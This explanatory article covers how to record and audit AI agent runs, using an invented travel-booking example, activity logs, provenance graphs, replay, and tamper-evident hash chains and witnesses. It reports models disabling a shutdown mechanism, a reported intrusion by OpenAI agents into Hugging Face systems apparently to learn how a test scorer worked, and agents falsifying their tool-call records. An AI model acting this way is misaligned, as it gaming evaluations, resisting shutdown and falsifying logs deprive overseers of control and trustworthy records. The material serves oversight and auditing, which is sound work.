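# Making an AI Agent's Actions Inspectable on Demand: Activity Logs, Plan Explanations and Sources

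## What it means to inspect an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web search or a payment form, and reading the results. A task may take a few calls or several hundred, and often nobody watches while the agent runs. Inspecting its work on demand means finding out later, whenever one chooses, what the agent did, why it did it and what its output is based on. People can only look up what was stored during the run, so whoever builds the agent has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the questions will be.

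An agent's finished output is a poor substitute for a record of how the agent produced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on the subject, points out that even a correct answer doesn't show which evidence supported it, whether the tool calls were justified, or where any failure began.

The practice has older roots in scientific computing and AI planning. Scientists who pass data through long chains of programs need to know afterwards which inputs and processing steps produced a given result. A record of this is called provenance. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV-DM, which Wang and colleagues count among the forerunners of their own framework. In AI planning, a program computes a sequence of actions from a formal description of a task, and researchers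 developed ways to explain why a plan contains the steps it does. For language model agents, OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* was an early statement of the idea in 2023. Its section on "legibility of agent activity" proposes that the party deploying an agent give users a ledger of the agent's actions.

### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final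 message.

Because the harness executes the tool call, it can also save it. In Bolin's sample data, one item holds the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier, and another holds the output under the same identifier, so a reader can match each request to its result. A separate item for the model's reasoning gives a human reader less to inspect, since it contains only a short plain-language summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

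A step is a single event in an agent's run, such as a model call or a tool call. A trace is the record of one run's steps, with their inputs and outputs, and a log stores traces. Wang and colleagues list what a trace may contain: instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, reads and writes to the agent's memory, messages between agents, intermediate claims and the final response. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) adds timestamps and call identifiers. It also separates tool inputs from tool outputs, since the inputs come from the agent and the outputs from its environment.

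A small mishap in one study shows why that separation is useful. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve people work with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, ordering a pizza with side dishes, read in the displayed log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser held two.

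An agent's prompt grows item by item as it works, but it is an unreliable trace of that work. Models can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so when the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list, which includes an encrypted item that no user can read. The agent continues the task, but much of the early detail is no longer in the prompt, so a trace has to be kept somewhere else.

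### An invented travel task

The task and prices in this example are invented. A user must get from Vienna to Munich by 14:00 on a refundable ticket and can spend at most €220. The agent finds three options, all of which arrive in time.

| Option | Price | Refundable? | Meets all the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | €118 | Yes | Yes |
| Flight | €95 | No | No |
| Flight | €260 | Yes | No, over budget |

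The agent then completes the task in six steps:

- s1: search trains
- s2: search flights
- s3: read the rail fare rules
- s4: read the airline fare rules
- s5: buy the train ticket
- s6: write the report

The numbering skips the model calls between steps, which a real trace would also include. A claim is one checkable statement in an agent's output, and the report makes three: (a) the ticket cost €118, (b) it is refundable until the day before departure, and (c) it was the cheapest option that met the conditions. Claim (c) is trivially true, because the train was the only option that met the conditions.

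### Three questions that need separate answers

A complete and accurate trace is enough to answer the question *What did the agent do?* It shows that the agent bought a train ticket at s5, along with the arguments it used and the seller's confirmation, but it does not show why. The agent may have checked all three options against the user's conditions and found that only the train met them. Or the model may have settled on the train as soon as the results of s1 came in, and the airline's rules it read at s4 had no effect on the choice. The trace would contain the same six steps in the same order in either case.

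*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating misconduct by AI models, states that "behavior underdetermines motivation." It collects ten cases in which a model did something alarming that turned out to have a more ordinary cause. In one, models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though their instructions forbade it. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the cause was confusion over which took priority, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown, and the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made this clear. The record of the action was accurate, but finding the reason for it took further runs with changed instructions.

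The post selects cases that support its point, and it calls the explanations "benign", which is generous for some of them, such as an overzealous drive to complete the user's goals. Still, the reason for a model's action affects which safeguards are enough. If a model deleted a file out of confusion, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but a model that deliberately set out to escape oversight would find a way around the filter too.

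Agents often explain why they acted, either in the reasoning text they write before acting or in reply to a later question. Builders can store this stated reason with the action. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a sample record from the diagnosis of a database fault, which includes the agent's intention (to rule out a network cause), its observation and its inference alongside the tool call. Such a record preserves what the agent wrote at the time, but it doesn't establish that the stated reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the action. OpenAI warned in 2023 that models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write out, and that asking an agent to justify itself afterwards is likely to yield a made-up account.

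A trace can still narrow the question. Vineis and colleagues go through a run step by step and check, for each of the user's requirements, whether the agent treats it as settled in its next action and whether anything in the trace so far supports that. The agent treats "refundable" as settled when it buys the ticket at s5, and the fare rules from s3 support this. If the agent had skipped s3, the check would show that the same purchase was unsupported. This method helps show whether the agent was justified in acting, but it shows less about why the agent acted. Vineis and colleagues also do not try to judge whether the agent's final answer is correct.

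Inspecting an agent's work also means checking what supports the claims in its report, and a list of actions shows this only in part. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an outcome from what supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without being evidence for anything. The order of steps doesn't establish dependence either. Step s4 comes before s5, but the purchase may not have depended on s4. *AgentTrails* (2026), which its developers call preliminary work, reconstructs such dependencies from chronological logs and draws them as a provenance graph, in which typed links join steps and data.

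A reader can confirm that every claim is supported and still not know what the agent did. Suppose a confirmation page failed to load and the agent bought the ticket twice. Claims (a), (b) and (c) could all still match their sources, and only the list of actions would show the second charge.

A source that supports a claim is not necessarily the source the claim came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Their example is a model that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then searched for a document that agreed. The citation is correct and the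 output is identical in both cases.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a language model can be led to cite a different source for the same claim. They gave a small model, with 7 billion parameters, a question and five passages, and had it end each sentence of its answer with one citation. Then they copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. The original source was still there, so a model that cites the passages it draws on should keep citing it. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode. On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, the citation moved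 to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the claims, and on a set drawn from the web, for 2.9%. These rates may not hold for larger models, or for agents that do their own searching, since Khan and Bhuyan supplied all the passages themselves.

Claim (b) could have the same problem. The model may have written "refundable until the day before departure" from what it learned about rail tickets in training, and then cited the rules it opened at s3. If those rules support the claim, this doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether (b) is true. It matters more to whoever runs the agent, because a model that works this way would write the same sentence about a fare with unusual rules, where it could be false.

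### Inspection, approval and monitoring

Inspection on demand is one of several ways to oversee an agent. Another is approval, where the agent stops before a consequential action and waits for the user's decision. In the travel task, it would show the user the train ticket before s5 and ask whether to buy it. A third is live monitoring, where a person or a second program follows the steps as they happen and can halt the run, for example if a payment exceeds €220. *Visibility into AI Agents* also treats real-time monitoring and activity logging as separate measures.

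Each way of checking an agent's work has different drawbacks. OpenAI says that a user who has to approve many actions must decide quickly and so gives each one less thought. Fatigue doesn't affect an automatic monitor, but the monitor may double the computing bill if it uses the same model as the agent, and malicious text that hijacks the agent may hijack the monitor too. OpenAI calls a ledger of actions a "lighter-touch method" because it covers a wider range of actions without slowing the agent much. But the review happens after the agent has acted, so OpenAI advises making actions without prior approval easier to reverse.

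The travel task meets this condition. If claim (b) holds, a user who opens the trace that evening and finds a mistake can return the ticket, provided departure is not the next morning. With the €95 flight, finding the mistake that evening would have been too late to recover the money, and only a check before the purchase would have helped. Inspection therefore complements monitoring and approval but cannot replace them when an action is final. It can also use the same records, since a monitor needs to see the steps too, and approvals are worth recording.

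### Who asks

The people who inspect an agent's work most often are probably users who want to check a result. They mostly want to know whether its claims are true, and to find out in less time than doing the task themselves would have taken. Eight of the twelve participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review its work. Nine complained that the reasoning text, screenshots and plans were too wordy, repetitive or hard to relate to distinct parts of the task. All twelve worked at a large technology firm and already knew such systems, so people outside the industry may well find these records harder to follow.

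An operator, the person or firm that runs the agent for others, usually inspects its work after a fault. Suppose the railway refuses to refund the ticket. The rules page saved at s3 may contain a different deadline from the one in the report, in which case the agent misread it. Or the page may match the report, but the arguments of s5 may show that the agent bought a different fare from the one it had read about. These two errors need different fixes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of incidents into system causes (such as the agent's training data), contextual causes (such as a planted text that hijacks the agent) and cognitive causes (such as misunderstanding the request). To tell them apart, it proposes that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

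Outside investigators have the hardest position, because they did not build the system and depend on what its owner kept. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report on an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. One was about the sequence of key actions, and another was about the agents' reasoning and how it changed. Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents that joined the attack at roughly 700, but they are more tentative about the motive, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how an automated scorer graded the agents' tests. They had the raw reasoning text of about 1,300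 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times. They also left much of the reading to other AI agents, whose errors they did not always catch.

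## Recording each step and how the steps depend on each other

The Hugging Face transcripts lacked the time of each step. Saving these times adds almost no overhead during a run, and they may be impossible to recover afterwards. A builder makes most choices like this once, in the harness, which then saves the same fields for every step.

### What to save at each step

Each field in this table lets a reader answer a different question about the travel task.

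| Field | What a reader can find out later |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the run, the step and its parent step | Which steps belong to this trip, and which step started which |
| Start and end time | How old the price from s1 was when the agent paid at s5 |
| Model and version | Whether a fault first appeared after a change of model |
| Exact context given to the model | Whether the model had the rail rules in its prompt when it chose the train |
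| Tool name and arguments | Which train, date and fare the agent asked for |
| Result | What the seller or web page returned, and whether the report matches it |
| Errors | Whether s4 failed, and whether the agent tried again |
| Authority | Whose request, account and permissions the agent used to pay |
| Approvals | Who agreed to the purchase, when, and what they saw before agreeing |

The parent identifier matters most when agents hand work to each other. If the travel agent passed the flight search to a second agent, the second agent's steps would have s2 as their parent, so a reader could tell them apart from the first agent's own steps.

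The exact context takes up the most space, because the harness sends the whole prompt again at every model call. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 300 steps the last prompt has 300,000 tokens, but the 300 prompts together have about 45 million. A builder can avoid most of this duplication by saving each item once and keeping, for each model call, a list of the items in the prompt. The list also shows which items were no longer in the prompt after the harness shortened it.

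A step can fail even though its error field is empty. For example, a web server may return a page that reads "temporarily unavailable" in a form the harness treats as a success. The error field for s4 would then be empty, and only the saved result would show that the agent never saw the airline's rules.

Records of authority and approvals matter if the user disputes the charge. Agreeing to "the train to Munich" is different from agreeing to a particular €118 fare, so an approval record should include the arguments exactly as the user saw them.

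### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how software reports what it is doing. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start and end time, an identifier and a set of named fields. Every span except the first also includes its parent's identifier, and all the spans of one request share a trace identifier, so they form a tree. A step in an agent's run corresponds to one span.

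The project's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of operations and fields so that one vendor's program can read another's traces. A run of the travel agent would be one `invoke_agent` span, with a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, with `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as examples. An operator who saved only the requested name could not tell whether the provider had changed the version between runs. Another field records why the model stopped writing, which separates a finished answer from one that hit a length limit. A builder can also save the list of tools available to the agent, which helps a reader understand why the agent did not do something else.

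OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets a requirement level for each field. For a tool call, the only field it always requires is the operation's name. It recommends the tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are "opt-in", so the software records them only if the builder turns them on. The text of prompts and answers is also left out by default because it is often large and sensitive. With the default settings, a trace would show that the agent made a purchase at s5 and how long it took, but not which ticket it bought or at what price.

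OpenTelemetry lets the builder put the content directly on the spans, which suits testing, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. It recommends separate storage for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, since that storage can have its own access rules. But the April 2026 text still had a "TODO" in place of a common format for these references, so a program from another vendor may not be able to follow them. That text also had no fields on agent and tool spans for the person who authorised or approved an action, so the builder has to add them.

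The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in each of five consecutive releases, one of which renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, directs readers to a new repository for the generative AI conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the repository marks the conventions as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. A builder can still use the conventions, but should save their version number with each trace. Otherwise, a search by provider could miss every run recorded before the field was renamed.

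One of Microsoft's agents handles faults in cloud services, and Microsoft publishes the fields it logs automatically. The agent logs nine types of event, including tool calls, model calls, handoffs between agents, and the user's approvals and rejections. Every event has a time, a trace identifier, a span identifier, a parent span identifier, and a thread identifier that links requests in the same conversation. Like Codex's log, this one pairs a tool call's arguments with its result through a shared identifier, so a start event without a matching end event indicates a call that never returned. For each fault, the log also records whether the agent worked autonomously or under review.

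Microsoft tells users that they can see "exactly what your agent did, when, and why". The published fields cover "what" and "when" well. For a model call, they include the model's identifier and the number of tokens (29,828 in the example prompt) but not the prompt's text. An operator with only these fields could see that an agent made a poor choice but not what information the model had at the time.

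### Why order and nesting do not show dependence

Neither the order of steps nor their parent identifiers establish which steps relied on which. A parent identifier only records which operation started a step. In the travel task, a single `invoke_agent` span starts all six steps, so the tree has one parent and six children whether or not the purchase relied on the airline's rules.

In a higher-stakes example from Wang and colleagues, a log may show that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user's instructions or the model's own reasoning. If an attacker wrote the page, an investigator needs to know where the address came from. In their framework, a missing link between two steps means that nobody has established a dependence, though one may still exist.

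### The W3C model and PROV-AGENT

The W3C's provenance model, PROV, has three kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is something that happens over time, and an agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity. The last term is broader than "AI agent", since it also covers people and organisations. Three of the model's links cover most of the travel task:

- **used** joins an activity to the data it took in: s5 used the list of trains.
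- **wasGeneratedBy** joins data to the activity that produced it: the confirmation wasGeneratedBy s5.
- **wasDerivedFrom** joins data to other data it came from: the price in claim (a) wasDerivedFrom the confirmation.

All three links point from a later item to an earlier one, so a reader can start at a claim and follow them back to its origins. An ordinary log often keeps a tool call and its output in one record. Turning the log into a graph requires splitting that record in two, because later steps use the output, not the call.

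*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV model to AI agents. It treats an AI agent as one type of PROV agent and adds two activities, tool execution and model invocation. A model invocation uses a prompt and generates a response, and the graph also includes the model's name, provider and settings. Another PROV link, wasInformedBy, connects a tool execution to the model invocations it relied on. The same graph contains the agent's prompts and decisions and ordinary data, such as sensor readings, so a reader can trace an error between them.

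Capturing all this takes little extra code. The builder adds one line above each tool's function and puts a wrapper around the AI model's interface, and the software then saves the inputs and outputs each time the tool or the AI model runs. The first version stores only the agent's identifier and name, although the data model can hold more, such as the version of each tool.

Souza and colleagues tried it on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of the part, a physics simulation explores several possible control decisions, a program scores them, and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one bad choice can affect later layers, and such processes can run for thousands of rounds. A researcher can use the graph to trace a faulty output back through the agent's decisions, prompts, scores and sensor data. Souza and colleagues call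 the evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

The graph is meant to show, among other things, which input data led an agent to a particular decision. The links described so far show only what was in the prompt, and a model may ignore most of its prompt.

### Nine relations, and the difference between influence and support

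Wang and colleagues define nine relations that distinguish these cases. Use, generate and derive are the three PROV links already described. Update, invalidate, trigger and depend-on are stricter versions of other PROV links. Support and contradict have no counterpart in PROV, because they require someone to compare what two pieces of content mean. In the last column, "recorded" means the harness saves the link during the run, "inferred" means a person or program works it out afterwards, and "declared" means the agent asserts it, for instance by citing a source.

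| Relation | Holds when | Example from the travel task | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness gave the data to the step | The prompt before s5 included the airline rules | Recorded |
| Generate | The step produced the data | s3 produced the saved copy of the rail rules | Recorded |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | The agent overwrites its note of the best price | Recorded if the store keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
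| Derive | One piece of content came from another by copying, summarising or similar | "€118" in claim (a) came from the confirmation | Inferred or declared |
| Depend-on | Without the data or earlier step, this step would have had different arguments or behaved differently | With another list of trains, s5 would have bought another ticket | Inferred |
| Trigger | Something caused the step to happen at all | An error at s4 causes a second attempt | Recorded if the harness starts the step automatically, otherwise inferred |
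| Support | The content, taken as true, gives enough reason to accept a claim or to take a step | The rail rules support claim (b) | Inferred or declared |
| Contradict | Two pieces of content cannot both be true | Two pages give different refund deadlines for the same fare | Inferred or declared |
| Invalidate | Later information of at least equal authority makes an item unusable as a reason | A notice that the train has sold out ends the plan to buy it | Inferred or declared |

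Merging any two of these would lose information. Suppose the agent misread the rail rules and wrote that the ticket was refundable until departure. That sentence derives from the rules page, but the page does not support it. A graph whose only link type was "came from" would make the mistake look like a properly sourced claim.

Depend-on and trigger are about influence, and testing for influence means changing one thing, rerunning the step and checking whether the agent acts differently. This test doesn't show whether the information was true. Testing for support means comparing two pieces of content, which an outsider can do without knowing anything about the run. The outsider does need to know how strong a reason must be to count as support. Wang and colleagues want this threshold fixed in advance, because two people with different thresholds will draw different graphs from the same trace.

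### The graph of the travel task

The graph below combines each model call with the step that followed it and labels the saved results d1 to d5. It covers the case where the flight search at s2 returned prices and times but no refund terms.

```
RECORDED DURING THE RUN
s1 search trains        used request            generated d1 (train, €118)
s2 search flights       used request, d1        generated d2 (flights, €95 and €260)
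s3 read rail rules      used request, d1 to d2  generated d3 (refund terms, train)
s4 read airline rules   used request, d1 to d3  generated d4 (refund terms, flights)
s5 buy train ticket     used request, d1 to d4  generated d5 (confirmation, €118)
s6 write report         used request, d1 to d5  generated claims a, b and c

INFERRED AFTERWARDS
d5                              supports          claim a (cost €118)
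d3 and d5                       jointly support   claim b (refundable)
request, d1, d2, d3 and d4      jointly support   claim c (cheapest that qualifies)
```

The recorded links from s5 lead to the request and all four earlier results, since all of them were in the prompt. The links are accurate but don't show which of these s5 actually used. Reading the arguments helps a little. If the train number and price in the purchase match d1, they probably came from there.

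Finding out whether d4 mattered requires a replay. The operator rebuilds the prompt as it stood just before s5, replaces d4 with a version in which the €95 flight is refundable, and runs the model again, stopping it before it pays. If the agent had compared the options, it would now try to buy the flight, which has become the cheapest option that qualifies. If it had settled on the train as soon as it saw d1, it would still try to buy the train ticket. Because a model's output varies between runs, the operator should run both versions of the prompt, with and without the change, several times before drawing a conclusion.

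*Which claims would lose their support if s4 had returned an error page?* Only claim (c) would, because without the airline's refund terms, nothing in the trace rules out the €95 flight. Claim (a) depends on the confirmation, and claim (b) depends on the confirmation and the rail rules. Claim (c) would still be true, but a reader could no longer verify it from the trace. Running s4 again would probably supply the terms needed to check it.

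A badly designed query can flag too many claims or too few. If it follows the recorded links forward from d4, it reaches s5 and s6, which both used d4, and flags all three claims. If the graph stores the support for claim (c) as five separate links, losing d4 leaves four, and the query may report that the claim still has support. The graph therefore has to record that claim (c) needs all five items.

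### Recording links or inferring them

The four ways of obtaining a link differ in what they cost, what they cover and how they go wrong.

| Method | Cost | Covers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness records it | Small, paid during every run | Use and generate, some updates and triggers | Includes data that made no difference |
| Someone replays the step | At least one rerun per possible link | Depend-on and trigger | Misses a source if another contains the same fact |
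| A person or model compares content | One judgement per possible link | Support, contradict, invalidate and derive | Judges disagree |
| The agent declares it | Almost nothing | Whatever the agent mentions | The agent may name a source it never used |

Recorded links include inputs that a step may not have depended on, but this makes them good for ruling dependencies out. If the harness never gave a document to a step, the step cannot have depended on it directly. This holds only if the harness records every way data can reach the model, including files and the agent's memory. Recorded links also cover only data. Wang and colleagues note that only a replay can establish that one step depended on another step having happened.

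Replay gives a much narrower answer, and the number of links to test grows quickly with the length of the run. If each step could depend on any earlier one, six steps have 15 possible links and 300 steps have 44,850, before any test is repeated. Replay can therefore answer a question about one step, such as s5, but is unlikely to be practical for mapping a whole run. It also requires the exact prompt, the saved results and access to the same version of the model.

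Replay can also miss real dependences. Suppose the rail rules page also listed the fare of €118. If the operator removes the price from either d1 or d3, the model can still read it in the other. The agent pays €118 in both reruns, so the test finds no dependence on either page, although the agent must have learned the price from one of them. Removing the price from both pages at once would reveal the dependence, but testing combinations adds many more reruns.

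A middle course is to label each value with its source and carry the label along as the program runs. This works well when ordinary code moves the value, for example when it copies a train number into a payment form. Wang and colleagues point out that it becomes hard once a model has summarised or paraphrased the value, or the agent has merged it with other notes in its memory.

Nobody can yet give a general error rate for inferred links. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries among the 71 works they reviewed and found none that tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool outputs through memory to claims, actions and repairs. They also found no agreed way to measure how complete a trace is or how accurate its links are. Few of the systems they reviewed recorded detailed provenance and used it for several purposes, such as checking claims and repairing errors, and the system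 descriptions contained little about protection against alteration. The review covers only literature they could reach by following citations from 15 starting works, and no second reader independently checked their classifications.

One run can have several defensible graphs, so more benchmarks of the usual kind would not solve the accuracy problem. Annotators may disagree, for example, about whether a page that was in the prompt but wasn't needed counts as a dependency. A score against one "correct" graph then partly measures how well the annotators agree. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring each link separately and weighting it by how many annotators drew it. They also suggest separate scores for recorded and inferred links, since anyone can check a recorded link against the log, while an inferred one depends on judgement. Even without a reference graph, a program can check a graph for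 internal contradictions, such as a step that used an item after something had invalidated it.

Wang and colleagues recommend that a builder with a limited budget log each step and spend the rest on the ability to replay steps and on written rules for judging whether a claim has support. Logging every token would cost more and wouldn't show what a step depended on or whether a claim has support.

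## Keeping the trace complete, unaltered and private

Replaying a step or following a claim back to its source only works if the trace contains every step and nobody has changed it. A recorder can miss a step, an agent may be able to edit its own log, and an operator may want to delete an embarrassing entry. A more complete trace also contains more private information, so the builder has to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

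### Where to record

An agent that can run commands on a computer can often change files there, which may include its own log. It could damage the log by accident, for example while clearing disk space, or alter it on purpose. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of tool calls, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and they expect the true share to be somewhat higher. The recorder should therefore run under a different account from the agent, preferably on a different machine, and the agent should not have permission to change or delete the recorder's stored data.

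| Place to record | What it captures | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent program | Prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and results | Whatever a tool does after the call | The operator, and the agent if it can reach the program or its files |
| A gateway through which tool calls pass | Requests and replies as the gateway forwarded them | Prompts, reasoning, and calls that take another route | The operator |
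| The system acted on, such as the railway's booking system | Bookings and payments that took effect | The agent's reasons, and most of what it only read | The system's owner |

Only the agent program has the full prompt, so an operator who wants to replay steps has to record them there. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that does this. It takes one line of code to set up and adds a line to a file for each tool call, model call, data access and approval. The recorder runs inside the agent's own program, but the package can also import records from a gateway, which gives the operator a source outside that program.

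A gateway is a separate program that forwards each tool call and keeps a copy. It only helps if the agent can't bypass it. A travel-booking agent with the user's card number in its prompt could type that number into any website it can open. If only the gateway holds the card number and adds it to payment requests, the agent can't use the card without leaving a record. The gateway can also hold each payment until the recorder confirms it has saved the request, but then the agent can't buy anything while the recorder is down.

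The railway's record is the best evidence of which tickets exist. But if the agent logs in with the user's account, that record may not show which of them bought each ticket. Giving the agent its own account or putting the run's identifier in the booking reference would fix this.

### Comparing two records

Suppose the payment tool resends its request whenever the railway takes too long to answer. At s5 the first request succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the tool sends a second one. The agent program's trace shows one tool call and a charge of €118. The gateway's log has two requests and one reply. The railway's list of bookings has two tickets, for €236 in total, which is over the user's €220 limit.

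An operator can find this gap by checking the trace against the railway's list, and the list against the trace. A booking with no matching step suggests that the trace is incomplete, while a purchase step with no matching booking suggests that the purchase failed or that the recorded confirmation is false. The comparison doesn't show why a booking is missing from the trace, since the user may have bought the second ticket by hand. It works best with a shared identifier, such as a booking number. Times and amounts alone may not distinguish two purchases of the same ticket made a few seconds apart, because the two systems' clocks can differ.

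The two records also have to be independent. If the gateway's log only copies messages from the agent program, or if one administrator can edit both records, their agreement is weak evidence. Some steps also don't appear in the railway's bookings. For example, reading the airline's fare rules at s4 changes nothing at the railway, so the gateway's log may be the only other record of that step.

Outside investigators can only compare the records they receive. After Wijk and colleagues noted in a draft report that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts. The final data still lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity and messages.

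### Hash chains and witnesses

Denying the agent access to the recorder does not protect the log from the agent's operator. If the user disputes the €118 charge, the operator has a reason to change the log and probably the means to do it.

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

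h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the record of step i, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The example below shows the chain for the travel task, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Hashes from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.

```
h1 = H(0000, record of s1) = 7c1e
h2 = H(7c1e, record of s2) = b402
h3 = H(b402, record of s3) = 19da
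h4 = H(19da, record of s4) = e65f
h5 = H(e65f, record of s5) = 3b88
h6 = H(3b88, record of s6) = a0c7
```

Suppose someone changes the price in the record of s5 from €118 to €108. A checker then recomputes the chain from the start. The first four hashes match, but the fifth is now 52d9, while the log has 3b88. If the person also replaces the stored h5 with 52d9, the mismatch moves to h6, because the stored h6 was computed from 3b88.

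**A deletion with a recomputed chain.** Someone removes s4, perhaps to hide that the airline's rules never loaded, and recomputes everything after it:

```
h1 to h3 unchanged
new h4 = H(19da, record of s5) = d713
new h5 = H(d713, record of s6) = 48fe
```

The log now has five entries, and every hash matches. A checker who has only this file cannot tell that a step is missing. Numbering the steps would not help, because the editor could renumber them before recomputing the hashes.

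A hash chain that the operator holds only catches careless changes, or changes by someone who cannot rewrite the rest of the file. The hash function is public and needs no key, so anyone who can delete a record and recompute the chain can also edit one and do the same. Help Net Security acknowledges that such a chain can't prove that every record was written, but it overstates the protection when it says the chain proves that nobody altered or reordered a record.

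The solution is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of log entries and the latest hash. After s6, the witness has the count 6 and the hash a0c7. The shortened log matches neither, since it has five entries and ends in 48fe. If the operator adds an invented step to bring the count back to six, the last hash still won't be a0c7. A checker can also use the stored count to find the right hash after the log has grown. When the log has nine entries, its sixth hash should still be a0c7.

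The witness doesn't need to see the records, so this protection reveals very little about the user. The protection covers only what was in the log when the witness stored its two values. If the witness stores them once a day, in the evening, someone can remove s4 that afternoon, and the witness will store the hash of the shortened log. Storing the values more often leaves less time to remove a record undetected. A witness also can't tell whether a record was true when the recorder saved it, so it is still useful to compare the log with the railway's bookings.

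Help Net Security points out that a witness run by the operator gives the operator's customers no assurance. This argument is sound, though Kuan stands to gain from it because he plans to fund his project by selling a witness service.

Digital signatures prevent an intruder or agent without the signing key from validly signing a recomputed chain. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) proposes signing each action with a key that the agent doesn't hold and storing the signed record where the agent can't reach it. An operator with the key could sign a recomputed chain, so customers who don't trust the operator still need a witness.

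### Merkle trees

Checking one record against the witness's hash can be slow with a chain, because the checker also needs every later record. According to Kuan, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 actions. To check the first entry in a log that long, someone would have to obtain and hash every later entry, many of which might contain private information unrelated to the question.

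A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The recorder hashes each record separately, then hashes the results two at a time, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For the travel task, with m1 as the hash of the record of s1 and so on, the tree looks like this:

```
                 root
              /        \
         m1234          m56
        /     \        /   \
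     m12      m34     m5   m6
    /   \    /   \
  m1    m2  m3   m4
```

The witness stores the root and the number of records. To prove that s3 is in the log, the operator hands over the record of s3 and three hashes: m4, m12 and m56. The checker then works upwards:

1. Hash the record of s3 to get m3.
2. Combine m3 with m4 to get m34.
3. Combine m12 with m34 to get m1234.
4. Combine m1234 with m56 and compare the result with the witness's root.

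If someone has changed the record of s3, the final result won't match. The checker never sees the other five records.

Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Fourteen levels hold 16,384 records and fifteen hold 32,768, so proving that one record is among 17,600 takes about 15 hashes, or 960 hexadecimal characters with SHA-256.

Such a proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the log is complete. An operator who removed s4 before the witness stored the root could still give valid proofs for the other five steps.

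### What privacy costs an investigator

The trace of the travel task contains the user's name, payment details and location on a certain day. If the agent searched the user's email for the time of the Munich meeting, the trace may also contain messages from that search. Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing among the open problems in their field. The methods below all reduce the privacy risk, but each makes some later question harder to answer.

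Redaction removes sensitive parts before the recorder saves them. Halo-record looks for these parts by matching common formats of passwords, keys and personal data. Pattern matching can find a card number, but it would probably miss a user's mention of visiting a sick relative. It can also remove too much, such as a long booking number that resembles a card number. Without that number, an investigator would find it harder to match s5 to the railway's list, and nobody could restore the number if the recorder kept no original.

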